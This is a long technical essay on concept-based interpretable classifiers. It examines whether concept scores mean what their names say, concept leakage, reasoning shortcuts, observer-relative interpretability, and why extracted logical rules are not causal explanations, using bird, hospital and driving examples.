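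None of these four studies tested logic explained networks. *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain et al., 2022) reports a survey in which people found logical explanations more useful and user-friendly than the word scores from LIME. That is encouraging, but people can like an explanation that doesn't help them predict the model's behaviour or notice its mistakes.

Homola and colleagues conclude that the field needs wider and more rigorous studies. *Explainable Malware Analysis*, a project poster by Homola, Balogh and colleagues, lists studies with malware analysts as a goal and leaves open whether shorter or longer formulas serve them better. The poster prints one formula in logical notation next to an English version: the file is an executable program and has a section that either has high entropy or is both writable and executable. An experiment could give each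 version to a different group of analysts, show a third group only the detector's answers, and compare how well the groups predict its answers on new files.

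## Whether the concepts mean what their names say

Anyone who reads the reserve's formula assumes that the score labelled "hooked bill" goes up when a photograph shows a hooked bill. Semantic-based regularisation and logic explained networks both rely on this assumption, but their usual measurements can't check it. The rule penalty depends only on the scores, and fidelity compares the answers that a formula and a network give for the same scores, so neither can show whether the scores match what is in the photographs.

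Suppose most of the reserve's pictures of birds of prey show them in flight, and the encoder has learned to score "hooked bill" from a plain blue background. The formula "webbed OR (longlegs AND NOT hooked)" may still match the task predictor on every photograph. The classifier would reject a heron in flight and accept a secretary bird standing in the grass, but a warden reading the formula would conclude that the classifier rejects long-legged birds of prey.

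### Where concepts come from

The most direct way to give a concept its meaning is to have people label photographs. CUB, the collection of bird photographs, has 312 yes-or-no labels for each photograph, or about 3.7 million in total, and many of them are wrong. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) cleaned them by a majority vote within each species, much as Barbiero and colleagues did.

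The vote removes mistakes but also changes what the label means. A photograph can now have the label "black belly" when the belly is out of sight. The encoder can get such a label right only by recognising the species from something else, and its score then means "belongs to a species with a black belly". The best encoder that Havasi and colleagues trained got all 112 remaining concepts right on 81.4% of test photographs, and the full model got the species right on 81.7%. We would expect such similar figures if the encoder mostly recognised a species and output that species' list of features.

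Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score, also suggest that concepts may not mean what their names say. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that the same parts of a photograph were used for several differently named concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency methods may not suit these models, so the maps are weak evidence. If the maps are accurate, though, the encoder may recognise a black-billed cuckoo first and then give "grey legs" a high score, which reverses the order in the rule that identified the bird by its grey legs and brown crown.

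Engineers who work with tables of numbers can define the concepts themselves. For their hospital data, Havasi and colleagues turned vital signs into 22 concepts such as "mild fever" and "severe hypotension" (very low blood pressure). These concepts have exact meanings and need no annotators, even for 796,250 records. But a doctor who uses a different threshold for "fever" will misread the formula, and the method works only if someone has already measured the right quantities. In text, the presence of a word can serve as a concept. The concept's name is then correct, but the word itself can be ambiguous, as "bank" may refer to money or to a river.

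Language models can supply concepts for hundreds of classes at very little cost. Vemuri and colleagues used one to obtain concept labels for each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Every photograph in a class then has the same labels, as with the species vote, but here nobody has looked at the photographs. In their comparison on CUB, a model of this type reached 74.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 75.2% of an ordinary bottleneck model, but this is little evidence that the concepts mean what their names say. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) adds in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the approach needs concepts that people can put into words and a large general-purpose model that covers the field, so it doesn't suit very specialised tasks.

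An algorithm can also discover the concepts, leaving people to name them afterwards. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, do this for graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. Their system, GLGExplainer, works as follows:

1. An existing tool picks out the pieces of each graph that mattered most to the network's answer.
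2. A second network turns each piece into a list of numbers, and the system assigns it to the nearest of a few learned cluster centres.
3. A logic explained network with an entropy layer learns to reproduce the original network's answers from the clusters that are present.
4. People look at typical pieces from each cluster and put a name in the formula in place of "P1" or "P2".

One test used artificial graphs containing a house, a grid or a wheel, where a graph belonged to class 1 if it had exactly two of these shapes. The logic explained network matched 96% of the original network's answers. Its formula also put graphs with all three shapes in class 1, which revealed that the original network wrongly did the same.

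The names are less convincing. One cluster gathered pieces with at least two shapes, and such pieces occurred only in class 1. One term of the original formula for class 1 was this cluster alone, which comes close to defining class 1 by itself. Azzolin and colleagues called the cluster "Mix" and replaced it in the formula with the shapes it contained. For molecules that cause mutations there were two clusters, "NO2" (a nitro group, a known warning sign) and "Others". Molecules with three or more fused rings also tend to cause mutations, but a formula with only these two names has no term for rings.

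With two clusters instead of six, the logic explained network still matched 93% of the answers for the artificial graphs. But the purity of the clusters, a measure of how well their contents belong together, fell from 0.84 to 0.42. The network can therefore match the answers well even when no name fits the concepts.

Researchers do the same with large language models. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, and then look for a human meaning for each one. There are far too many for a person to inspect them all carefully.

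### Leakage

A score can also track its concept well but contain information about the task beyond the concept it is named after, which is called concept leakage. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs with only two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the concepts should be useless. But suppose the encoder gives cats 0.98 for fur and 0.96 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse. The task predictor can then tell them apart just by checking which score is larger.

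Joint training rewards this trick. The encoder and the task predictor learn together, and the objective they minimise is the class error plus λ times the concept error. With cross-entropy, lowering one score from 0.98 to 0.96 adds about 0.02 to the concept error. If that change lets the task predictor identify the animal, the class error falls from ln 2, or 0.69, to almost nothing. The trick therefore lowers the objective unless λ is above about 30.

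Espinosa Zarlenga gives a formal definition. Let C be the true concept, Ĉ its score, Y the class and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. There is task leakage if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0 because every animal has fur, and the left-hand side is ln 2, the maximum for two equally common classes. Inter-concept leakage has the same definition, with another concept in place of Y.

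Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by having models grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using only one of the ten clinical concepts that doctors use. They compared joint training with sequential training, where the task predictor learns from the scores of an already trained encoder, and independent training, where it learns from the true concept values. The table gives the typical size of the error in the grade (the root mean square error), with the range over the ten concepts in the first column.

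| Source of the concept values | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |

A score that contained only the concept could not predict the grade better than the concept's true value does. The jointly trained scores predicted it better for every concept, and these models lost very little accuracy when they used only one of the ten concepts. A doctor who saw that one concept was enough to predict the grade well would draw a false conclusion about arthritis.

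Sequential training is not always as safe as this table suggests, even though the encoder learns without any knowledge of the grades. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained an encoder to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using training and test images that included no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false of every image, so a second network should have told odd digits from even ones only 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores still varied from image to image, roughly in line with the main way the images differ, and that difference alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. Any graded score will tend to contain such information.

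The mismatch between concepts and their names gets worse when the model lacks a concept it needs. In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true, and the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two facts settle the answer when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the third, so the best possible accuracy from the two alone is 75%. Jointly trained models exceeded 90% when λ was small. Each of their two concept scores had also become a fairly good predictor of the third fact.

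On CUB, Havasi and colleagues trained a joint model with λ = 0.01 that named the species correctly on 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right on only 0.1%. The individual concepts could still be fairly accurate, because if each were right 94% of the time, independently of the others, all 112 would be right together on about 0.1% of photographs. But with λ = 0.1, the model got all 112 right on 47.9% of photographs, with almost the same species accuracy, so the smaller λ had clearly made the concepts less accurate.

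Leakage also affects corrections. When a warden changes a falcon's score for "webbed feet" to 0, she also removes any other information the score carried. Havasi and colleagues found that sequential and joint models became less accurate as people replaced scores with true values, and still made mistakes even when every score had been replaced.

### What rounding removes

The formula of a logic explained network is built from rounded concept scores, so it can't use the class information that leaks through the exact scores for "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both round to (1, 1), but the network receives the unrounded scores and still distinguishes them. The formula therefore has lower fidelity to the network, which still relies on the leakage.

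GLGExplainer avoids this by rounding inside the model. Each piece of a graph counts fully towards the nearest cluster and not at all towards the others, so the logic explained network does not receive the distances. When Azzolin and colleagues turned rounding off, the network matched the original answers well but the formulas did not. Rounding more than doubled the formulas' fidelity.

Rounding the concepts usually lowers accuracy. In Vemuri and colleagues' comparison, a bottleneck model with rounded concepts reached 63.6% on CUB and 47.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.2% and 55.4% with graded concepts. Havasi and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy by predicting the concepts one after another, so that the prediction for "scales" can depend on the one for "fur", and by adding unnamed yes-or-no concepts to capture information the named ones missed. With both additions, total training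 time was nearly six times that of the graded models on the bird data and about 19 times on the hospital data.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a way to keep some of the confidence that rounding discards. The method runs the encoder several times with randomly chosen units switched off, rounds the scores each time and averages the rounded results. On data where the concepts were deliberately irrelevant, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected by chance. Averaging the unrounded scores gave higher accuracy, which suggests that those scores leaked information beyond the concepts.

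Even when concept scores are rounded to yes or no, the concepts can carry more information than their names suggest if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by cutting the space of digit images at random, so the concepts had no meaning. With 100 such concepts, a network that received the true yes-or-no values correctly classified digits as odd or even 78% of the time. Graded scores raised this to 92%. A long formula can therefore be accurate because its concepts together describe the whole image, and the reader would be wrong to attribute that accuracy to what any of the names mean.

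Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only an incomplete list will be inaccurate. With 22 concepts on CUB, a model without leakage was 47.6% accurate, while one with 500 additional unnamed units was 73.3% accurate. With an extra training penalty for errors made when given the true concept values, the second model also responded well to corrections. Its named scores were about as accurate as the first model's, and for a typical species, more than four of its five largest weights belonged to the same concepts as in the first model. Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage "benign" and sees no reason to prefer the less accurate model.

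That is a good argument for someone who wants accurate answers and the ability to correct them, but a weaker one for someone who wants to read a formula. The large weights may belong to named concepts, but 26 points of accuracy come from units that a formula over those concepts can't include. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if concepts are missing. This conflates describing the model with describing birds, which Facchini and Termine distinguish. If a model receives only rounded concepts, a formula over them can describe the task predictor completely, even if it describes birds poorly.

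### Reasoning shortcuts

In the cases so far, somebody had labelled the concepts. In semantic-based regularisation, outputs such as "mammal" may have no labels of their own, so their meaning has to come from the rules. This allows a different error, called a reasoning shortcut, in which the model obeys the rules and predicts the labels, but its concepts mean something other than intended.

The simplest case uses XOR. Suppose the wardens label each pair of photographs with a single fact y, true if exactly one of the two shows a waterbird. The encoder has to work out a ("the first shows a waterbird") and b ("the second does") from the rule y = a XOR b. An encoder could get both backwards and output NOT a and NOT b.

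With 0 for false and 1 for true, a XOR b is true exactly when a + b is odd. The backwards encoder's sum is (1 − a) + (1 − b) = 2 − (a + b), which is odd exactly when a + b is odd. Every label therefore stays correct. The same is true of scores between 0 and 1. The product version of XOR is a + b − 2ab, and replacing a by 1 − a and b by 1 − b gives

(1 − a) + (1 − b) − 2(1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − 2ab.

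The labels and the rule assign the same loss to both encoders, so no number of labelled pairs can favour the right one.

The reserve's formula has a similar flaw. An encoder could score "long legs" for every bird without a hooked bill, and "hooked bill" for every bird without long legs. In terms of the bird's actual features, the part in brackets, "longlegs AND NOT hooked", then becomes "NOT hooked AND longlegs", so the classifier gives the same answers as before. The model now labels a sparrow as having long legs and a hooked bill, but still correctly classifies it as a land bird.

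Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how to count these solutions. Assume that each photograph determines its true concepts. Let g be a true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the encoder outputs, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. We then count the mappings α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

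In the XOR example, a network can map each of the four combinations to either of the two combinations with the same label, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible mappings, only one of which is intended. The reserve's formula outputs "yes" for five combinations and "no" for three, so it allows 5⁵ × 3³ = 84,375 mappings. These mappings aren't equally likely to result from training, and many would be hard for a network to learn, but all of them fit the labels.

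The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations that occur in the data, the training objective and the architecture of the encoder. Marconato and colleagues tested three methods, including the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which are both closely related to semantic-based regularisation. Their first tasks were XOR with three inputs and the addition of two handwritten digits, and the data contained every combination. Among the runs that predicted the labels almost perfectly, all of those on XOR and 83% to 100% of those on addition had learned a shortcut.

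In another experiment, making each output depend on only one true concept removed the shortcuts completely. One way to do this is to use the same network for every concept. With three inputs, a shared network that reverses one concept reverses all three, which changes the answer. Sharing the network would not help with two inputs, because reversing both leaves the answer unchanged.

Learning the intended concepts is harder on real data. In BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes with 21 concepts, the model has to decide whether a car should stop, go forward or turn. A method that guarantees compliance with the traffic rules reached an F1 score of 71.4% on the decisions and 39.4% on the concepts. Under the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop", for example, a model can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop the car every time. If engineers reuse these concepts in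 an ambulance, which is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may fail to stop for a pedestrian.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review later work, including 2024 benchmark work in which shortcuts affected a variety of tasks, and theoretical work on identifiability, the question of whether the rules and the data leave only one possible meaning for each concept. They conclude that changing how logic is combined with networks is not enough to prevent shortcuts, and that there is still no effective remedy that avoids expensive annotation. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, as when a set of sums all remain correct if the digits 1 and 2 are swapped. It treats the search for alternative meanings as a constraint satisfaction problem,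 like a Sudoku, which should let engineers find some ambiguities before training.

### What the remedies cost

The next table shows how several remedies performed in the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues. The task was again to add two digits, but the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The figures are F1 scores for the concepts, in percent. DeepProbLog uses probabilistic logic to calculate the label from the concepts.

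| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With nothing added, the semantic loss had an F1 score of 99.3% on the sums while getting practically every digit wrong.

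Concept labels address the problem, and if they cover every concept in every combination, only the intended mapping is left. But the rules were supposed to avoid that annotation, and the labels can be wrong. For the driving scenes, concept labels raised the F1 score for concepts from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered the score for decisions from 71.4% to 68.2%. The labels failed for left turns because the annotators had marked many of the relevant concepts as absent.

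Reconstruction requires another network to redraw the image from the concepts and some information about style. This discourages the encoder from merging two digits into one, because the redrawn image would be worse. It doesn't prevent the encoder from swapping them. The backwards encoder in the XOR example keeps all the information, so a network could still redraw the photographs from it. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) had already discussed the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels. The entropy term favours using all values of a concept equally often, which helps against merging but is wrong for concepts that are rare.

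Training on several tasks that share concepts can work very well. If the encoder reads both a 1 and a 3 as a 2, their sum is still 4, but their product changes from 3 to 4. On a small set of digit pairs, models trained on sums alone had a concept F1 score of about zero. Those trained on products alone reached between 38% and 78%, and with both tasks all three methods exceeded 98%. However, a second task helps only if the misread concepts give wrong answers on it. Learning "a AND b" as well as "a XOR b" would expose the backwards encoder, but not one that swaps a and b. Engineers may also have no second task with labels.

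Expressing uncertainty can warn the reader about the concepts, though it doesn't correct them. If the rules allow both the right encoder and the backwards one, a score of 0.5 for each concept would accurately reflect what training has settled. An encoder that scores its concepts independently can't express this, because two independent scores of 0.5 also make the label a coin toss. It would have to represent that the concepts are either both right or both reversed. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes using several networks that arrive at different shortcuts and combining their scores. This multiplies the computation needed for training, but engineers could see from the disagreements which concepts to pay annotators to label.

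### A concept shared with a particular observer

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) point out in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a concept's intended meaning, which the discussion so far has taken for granted, depends on the reader. The term "intraepithelial" may be essential for a doctor but meaningless to a patient, and annotators may understand a familiar word differently from the person who later reads the explanation. Marconato et al. therefore define interpretability as alignment between a model's variables and the concepts of a specific observer.

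They ask us to imagine that the observer has a set of knobs, one for each of her concepts. Turning the knob for leg length changes the legs of the bird and nothing else, and she can watch the model's scores as she does so. The scores are aligned with her concepts if two conditions hold:

- Each score responds to only one knob. As long as that knob stays where it is, the score stays the same, whatever she does with the others.
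- As she turns that knob one way, the score on average keeps moving in one direction.

She can then match the scores to her concepts and transfer the names. The paper also proves that aligned scores have no leakage. A "red light" score that also responds to pedestrians fails the first condition. A score that is high for short and long legs but low for medium ones fails the second.

The second condition allows the score to move in either direction, so the backwards encoder passes. The encoder that swapped legs and bills also passes, since its "long legs" score responds only to the bill. Alignment therefore guarantees that a suitable name exists, but the engineers still have to check that they used it. If they find the swap, they can repair the formula by renaming two concepts. Renaming can't fix the car's "red light" score, because the driver has no single concept that covers both red lights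 and pedestrians.

Whether a concept means what its name says can depend on who reads the formula. Coots have lobed toes, with separate flaps of skin instead of a web. Suppose a warden calls these feet webbed, and the engineers train the encoder on her labels. The score for "webbed feet" then depends on a single concept in her vocabulary. An ornithologist treats webbed and lobed feet as two concepts, and the score responds to both. The network is therefore aligned with the warden's concepts but not with the ornithologist's, even though the formula's fidelity to the network is the same for both readers.

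In this case the definition seems too strict. The ornithologist can read the formula as well as the warden once she has a note explaining that "webbed" includes lobed feet. Marconato and colleagues accept that an observer may understand a blend of concepts if their meanings are compatible, and they say that user studies would have to determine which blends people can understand. A note would not help much if the score combined foot shape with the colour of the sky.

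If the engineers had used the ornithologist's labels instead, the score for a coot would be low. The warden would think this was a mistake and change the score to 1, and the answer would switch from "land bird" to "waterbird". The new answer would be correct, but she would have overridden an encoder that was working as the engineers intended.

Nobody can adjust the features of a real bird one at a time. Pairs of photographs that differ in a single feature are a partial substitute, but they are hard to find, and changing one feature can also change others. An easier check is to have each reader label a few hundred photographs, including some of unusual birds, without seeing the encoder's scores. The warden and the ornithologist would then discover that they disagree about coots before either relied on the formula.

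## Why a logical rule is not a causal explanation

Even if every concept is accurately named and the formula matches the network on every photograph, a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from the formula. Suppose a hospital's software predicts that a patient will die and displays a rule that mentions a stroke. The family wants to know why the patient is dying, and the rule can't explain that because the answer depends on the patient's body and treatment. An examiner who wants to know why the software predicted death needs to understand its scores and computations, which the rule only partly explains.

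*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical model that infers smoking from lung cancer, and then a heart attack from smoking. In reality, smoking causes lung cancer, not the other way round. A user who knows the order of the model's inferences can correctly predict that changing the entry for lung cancer will change the predicted risk of a heart attack, but she would be wrong to expect that curing the cancer would undo the smoking.

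Dominici and colleagues call a model causally opaque when its users can't work out what it would do if some variable were different. Facchini and Termine use the term for a model's failure to show what causes the phenomenon it predicts, which they count as one form of link opacity. The model with the reversed order could be causally transparent in the first sense and opaque in the second.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

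The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. For example, a warden who wants to know about ducks might consider a single variable, whether a pond has duckweed on it.

| Level | The warden's question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | I see duckweed on this pond. How likely are ducks? | P(ducks given duckweed) |
| Intervention | If I put duckweed on this pond, how likely are ducks? | P(ducks given do(duckweed)) |
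| Counterfactual | This pond had duckweed, and ducks came. Would they have come without it? | P(ducks had there been no duckweed, given duckweed and ducks) |

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The symbol "do" distinguishes this from observing that value. Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* lists what the upper two levels, interventions and counterfactuals, require. We can estimate the effects of interventions from randomised trials or calculate them from a causal model. For counterfactuals, we need equations that give each variable's value in terms of its causes, or at least some knowledge of what those equations are like.

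Facchini and Termine point out that machine-learning systems usually work at the level of association because they learn from observational data. Logic explained networks also work at this level.

### One formula, three ponds

The argument that a formula can't answer questions about interventions has four premises:

1. The extraction procedure uses only the combinations of values that occur in the data, and how often they occur.
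2. Different causal structures can produce the same combinations equally often.
3. The procedure therefore gives the same formula for all of these structures.
4. The same intervention can have different effects in them.

The formula alone doesn't determine the effect of the intervention, because the same intervention can have different effects in structures that share a formula.

Two variables are enough to prove the second and fourth premises. Suppose that half of the reserve's ponds have both duckweed and ducks, and the other half have neither. The formula is

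ducks(x) ↔ duckweed(x),

and it has no exceptions. Here are three ways in which the ponds could have come to be like this:

- Duckweed grows on half of the ponds by chance, and ducks go wherever they find it.
- Ducks settle on half of the ponds by chance and bring duckweed in on their feet.
- Half of the ponds happen to be shallow, and shallow water attracts ducks and also lets duckweed grow.

Now the warden intervenes on a pond picked at random.

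| | Duckweed attracts ducks | Ducks bring duckweed | Shallow water causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ducks if she sees duckweed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of ducks if she adds duckweed | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of duckweed if she brings in ducks | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first row is the same in all three columns, so she could not learn which case applies from more observations of this kind, however many she made. Adding duckweed to an empty pond brings ducks only in the first case. In the other two, the chance of 1/2 comes from the ponds that had ducks anyway.

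Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that cases like this are the norm. Their theorem is about structural causal models, in which an equation determines each variable from its causes and unobserved factors. For almost all of these models, in a precise mathematical sense, even complete data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy don't determine the answers to all questions at a higher level. They cite the older slogan "no causes in, no causes out" as an informal version of this result.

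Causal knowledge is still possible under the theorem, but data from the lower level must be combined with additional assumptions. *Causal Inference* (2025) includes this need in its definition of the field. If the warden knows that the duckweed was there before the ducks and that nothing else affects both, only the first column remains. She can learn these two facts by watching the ponds over time or from ecology, but not from the formula.

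### "If and only if" has no direction

A logical arrow doesn't show the direction of causation, although a reader can easily mistake it for a causal arrow. The double arrow is symmetrical, so "ducks if and only if duckweed" and "duckweed if and only if ducks" are the same statement. A one-way arrow can run from effect to cause. "If there is smoke, there is fire" is a good rule, although fire causes smoke. It is logically equivalent to "if there is no fire, there is no smoke", which runs from cause to effect. Users of a logic explained network can choose between necessary and sufficient conditions, but this choice doesn't tell them what causes what.

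Reading the bird rules causally would usually reverse cause and effect. A cuckoo has grey legs because it is a cuckoo, and painting another bird's legs grey would not change its species. This mistake is easier to make in medicine than with birds. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that bases a diagnosis of lung cancer on "smoker" and "cough". The explanation presents both concepts in the same way, so a patient might conclude that cough syrup reduces the risk of cancer.

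### Two rules about death

The MIMIC-II experiments include a published case of this kind. Ciravegna and colleagues trained one μ network, the design that prunes input concepts, on the true outcomes of intensive-care patients. They trained another to imitate a black-box classifier for the same task. Among the best rules they extracted are these two, the first from the network that learned from outcomes and the second from the imitator:

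- death ↔ stroke AND high age AND NOT atrial fibrillation
- death ↔ stroke AND atrial fibrillation AND NOT high severity score AND NOT normal weight

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm. The severity score, SAPS-I, summarises how ill a patient is early in the stay. "Death" means that the patient had died by 28 days after admission.

For elderly stroke patients without atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), the first rule predicts death and the second predicts recovery. For those with atrial fibrillation, a severity score that isn't high and a weight outside the normal range, the first predicts recovery and the second predicts death. Read as causal claims, the first rule implies that atrial fibrillation saves elderly stroke patients, and the second implies that it kills some of them. The second also implies that a patient could survive by becoming more severely ill.

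The rules don't contradict each other, because the first describes one network's outputs and the second indirectly describes the black box. Each can be used to predict a model's answer, with a reported fidelity of 88.4%. I would be cautious about that figure for the imitator, because its fidelity, explanation accuracy, formula length and consistency are all identical to the first network's, down to the second decimal place where the paper prints two. That would be a remarkable coincidence for two networks with such different rules.

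The formulas also predict patients' outcomes to some extent when used directly as classifiers, with a reported explanation accuracy of about 72%. This holds for patients like those in the data, who were all in intensive care at one hospital and received the treatments it gave at the time.

Those treatments are one reason neither rule is medical advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that elderly stroke patients have a 55% risk of dying, and that untreated atrial fibrillation raises it to 65%. The hospital's doctors know this, so they give every patient with atrial fibrillation an extra treatment, which lowers the risk to 35%. In the records, 55% of patients without atrial fibrillation die, compared with 35% of patients with it. A network trained on these records would output "death" for the first group and "recovery" for the second, and the extracted formula would be the first rule above.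 The rule would correctly summarise the data and the network. But if the hospital concluded that patients with atrial fibrillation were at low risk and stopped the extra treatment, their risk of dying would rise from 35% to 65%.

We don't know whether anything like this happened at the real hospital. The pattern could also come from how patients reach intensive care, for example if doctors admit people with atrial fibrillation when they are less ill than other patients. Or it could be an accident of one training run. The formula would be the same in all these cases.

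Checking more models helps only with the last possibility. Stroke appears in all eight rules for death that Ciravegna and colleagues print, across four methods and both tasks, whereas atrial fibrillation appears in three and has the opposite sign in one of those. This is fairly good evidence that stroke is associated with death in these records. But we know from medicine, not from the rules, that strokes kill people. A symptom that every dying patient happened to share would have appeared in the rules just as reliably.

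### Changing a score and watching the answer

The examiner's question is much easier to answer because she can experiment on the software. She can set "stroke" to 0, leave everything else alone and run the task predictor f again. This is a real intervention, and it needs no randomised trial or patients. She can repeat it on the same record as often as she likes, so she can also answer the counterfactual question of what f would have predicted for this patient without the stroke. If the formula agrees with f on every combination of concepts, she can get all of these answers from the formula without running f. A formula can therefore be a correct causal description of how the task predictor's output depends on its inputs, which is the best argument for calling such a rule an explanation.

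However, this depends on the words "every combination", and the data may lack some combinations. Suppose every web-footed bird in the reserve's photographs also has a flat bill, and no other bird has one. One network uses only the feet and another uses only the bill. If both concepts remain after pruning, the procedure extracts "webbed AND flatbill" from both networks, with perfect fidelity. According to the formula, the answer should change when a warden sets a duck's score for "webbed feet" to 0, but only the first network's answer does. This is the same problem as with the ponds, but here the engineers can solve it by feeding the missing combinations to f.

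In much of the research on concept models, "intervention" means that a person replaces a wrong concept score with the right one, as when the warden corrects the score for a falcon's muddy feet. Dominici and colleagues call this a ground-truth intervention. A do-intervention is more general because it can set the score to any value, true or false. Accuracy after ground-truth interventions measures how well a model uses corrections, but it is weak evidence of whether a user can foresee the effects of other changes.

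The value entered for a concept also matters. For models with graded scores, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) follows an earlier proposal and uses the 5th or 95th percentile of the concept's activations instead of 0 or 1. A formula treats 0 and 0.1 alike, but f may react differently to a score it has never received.

### What if he had not smiled?

Changing one concept score while keeping the others fixed shows how the task predictor responds. But people often want to know what would happen if the person in the photograph were different, and then the other concepts may have to change too. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) showed that concept models can't answer such questions in general.

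Their example is a classifier that rates faces, and its rule is equivalent to

attractive ↔ smiling OR high cheekbones.

A classifier labels a photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones "attractive", and we want to know how it would have labelled him if he had not smiled. If we set "smiling" to 0 and leave the cheekbones unchanged, the label is still "attractive". But smiling lifts the cheeks, so his cheekbones might not have looked high without the smile. In the example, 60% of smiling people appear to have high cheekbones, compared with 30% of the others. How likely it is that his would not have looked high depends on how smiles and cheekbones are connected, and at least two accounts of that connection fit the data.

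- In the first, separate chance factors decide how a person's cheekbones look with a smile and without one. His smiling face tells us nothing about his serious one, so the chance that his cheekbones would still look high is 30%.
- In the second, 60% of people have a bone structure that always shows when they smile and shows half the time when they don't. That gives the same 60% and 30% overall. The man must have this bone structure, so his chance is 50%.

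The rest of the rule is false without a smile, so these are also the chances that the classifier would still have output "attractive". (Hwang and colleagues print 20% for the first account, but the probabilities they state give 30%. The accounts still differ.) Editing only the score gives 100%.

The two accounts predict the same results for everything we could observe, including an experiment in which we told randomly chosen people to smile or not. They differ only in the counterfactual for this particular man, so even a perfect randomised trial would not show which number is right.

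Hwang and colleagues also prove that the data determine the answer to a question about changing a concept exactly when the classifier uses none of that concept's effects. If we drop cheekbones from the classifier, it uses only the smile, and the answer is a definite "not attractive". To apply this test, engineers need to know only which concepts are effects of smiling, not the whole causal structure. Dropping cheekbones makes the classifier less accurate, because it loses any other information they provided.

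The examiner with the hospital software faces the same choice. If the examiner sets "stroke" to 0 and leaves the blood pressure, the severity score and 87 other features unchanged, the input may describe a medically impossible patient. The result shows exactly how the software responds to that input, but it doesn't predict what the output would have been if the patient had never had a stroke.

### Other routes from the photograph to the answer

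A photograph may also affect the answer by routes other than a concept score. In the reserve's classifier, everything passes through three scores, although these can leak other information about the class. Many newer models add other routes to improve accuracy.

Concept embedding models, which Dominici and colleagues use for comparison, calculate two lists of numbers from each photograph for every concept. One list, c⁺, stands for "present" and the other, c⁻, for "absent". The model passes on a mixture,

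v·c⁺ + (1 − v)·c⁻,

where v is the concept score. When a user sets v to 1, the rest of the network receives c⁺ alone. But c⁺ still comes from the photograph and differs from one photograph to the next. Two photographs on which the user has set every concept to the same value can therefore get different answers, and no formula over the concepts can say why.

### Models with a causal graph

Some researchers reply that the fault lies with the simple structure of concept models, not with concepts themselves. An ordinary bottleneck model assumes that concepts are independent of one another and that each directly causes the answer. Dominici and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their causal concept graph model, each named variable (a concept or a class) has a predictor that can use the other named variables and unnamed numbers from the photograph. Training determines which variables each predictor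 uses. It starts from how much uncertainty one label leaves about another, then removes weak links and penalises loops to produce a graph of one-way arrows. A do-intervention fixes a variable and deletes the arrows into it. The change then affects only variables further along the arrows.

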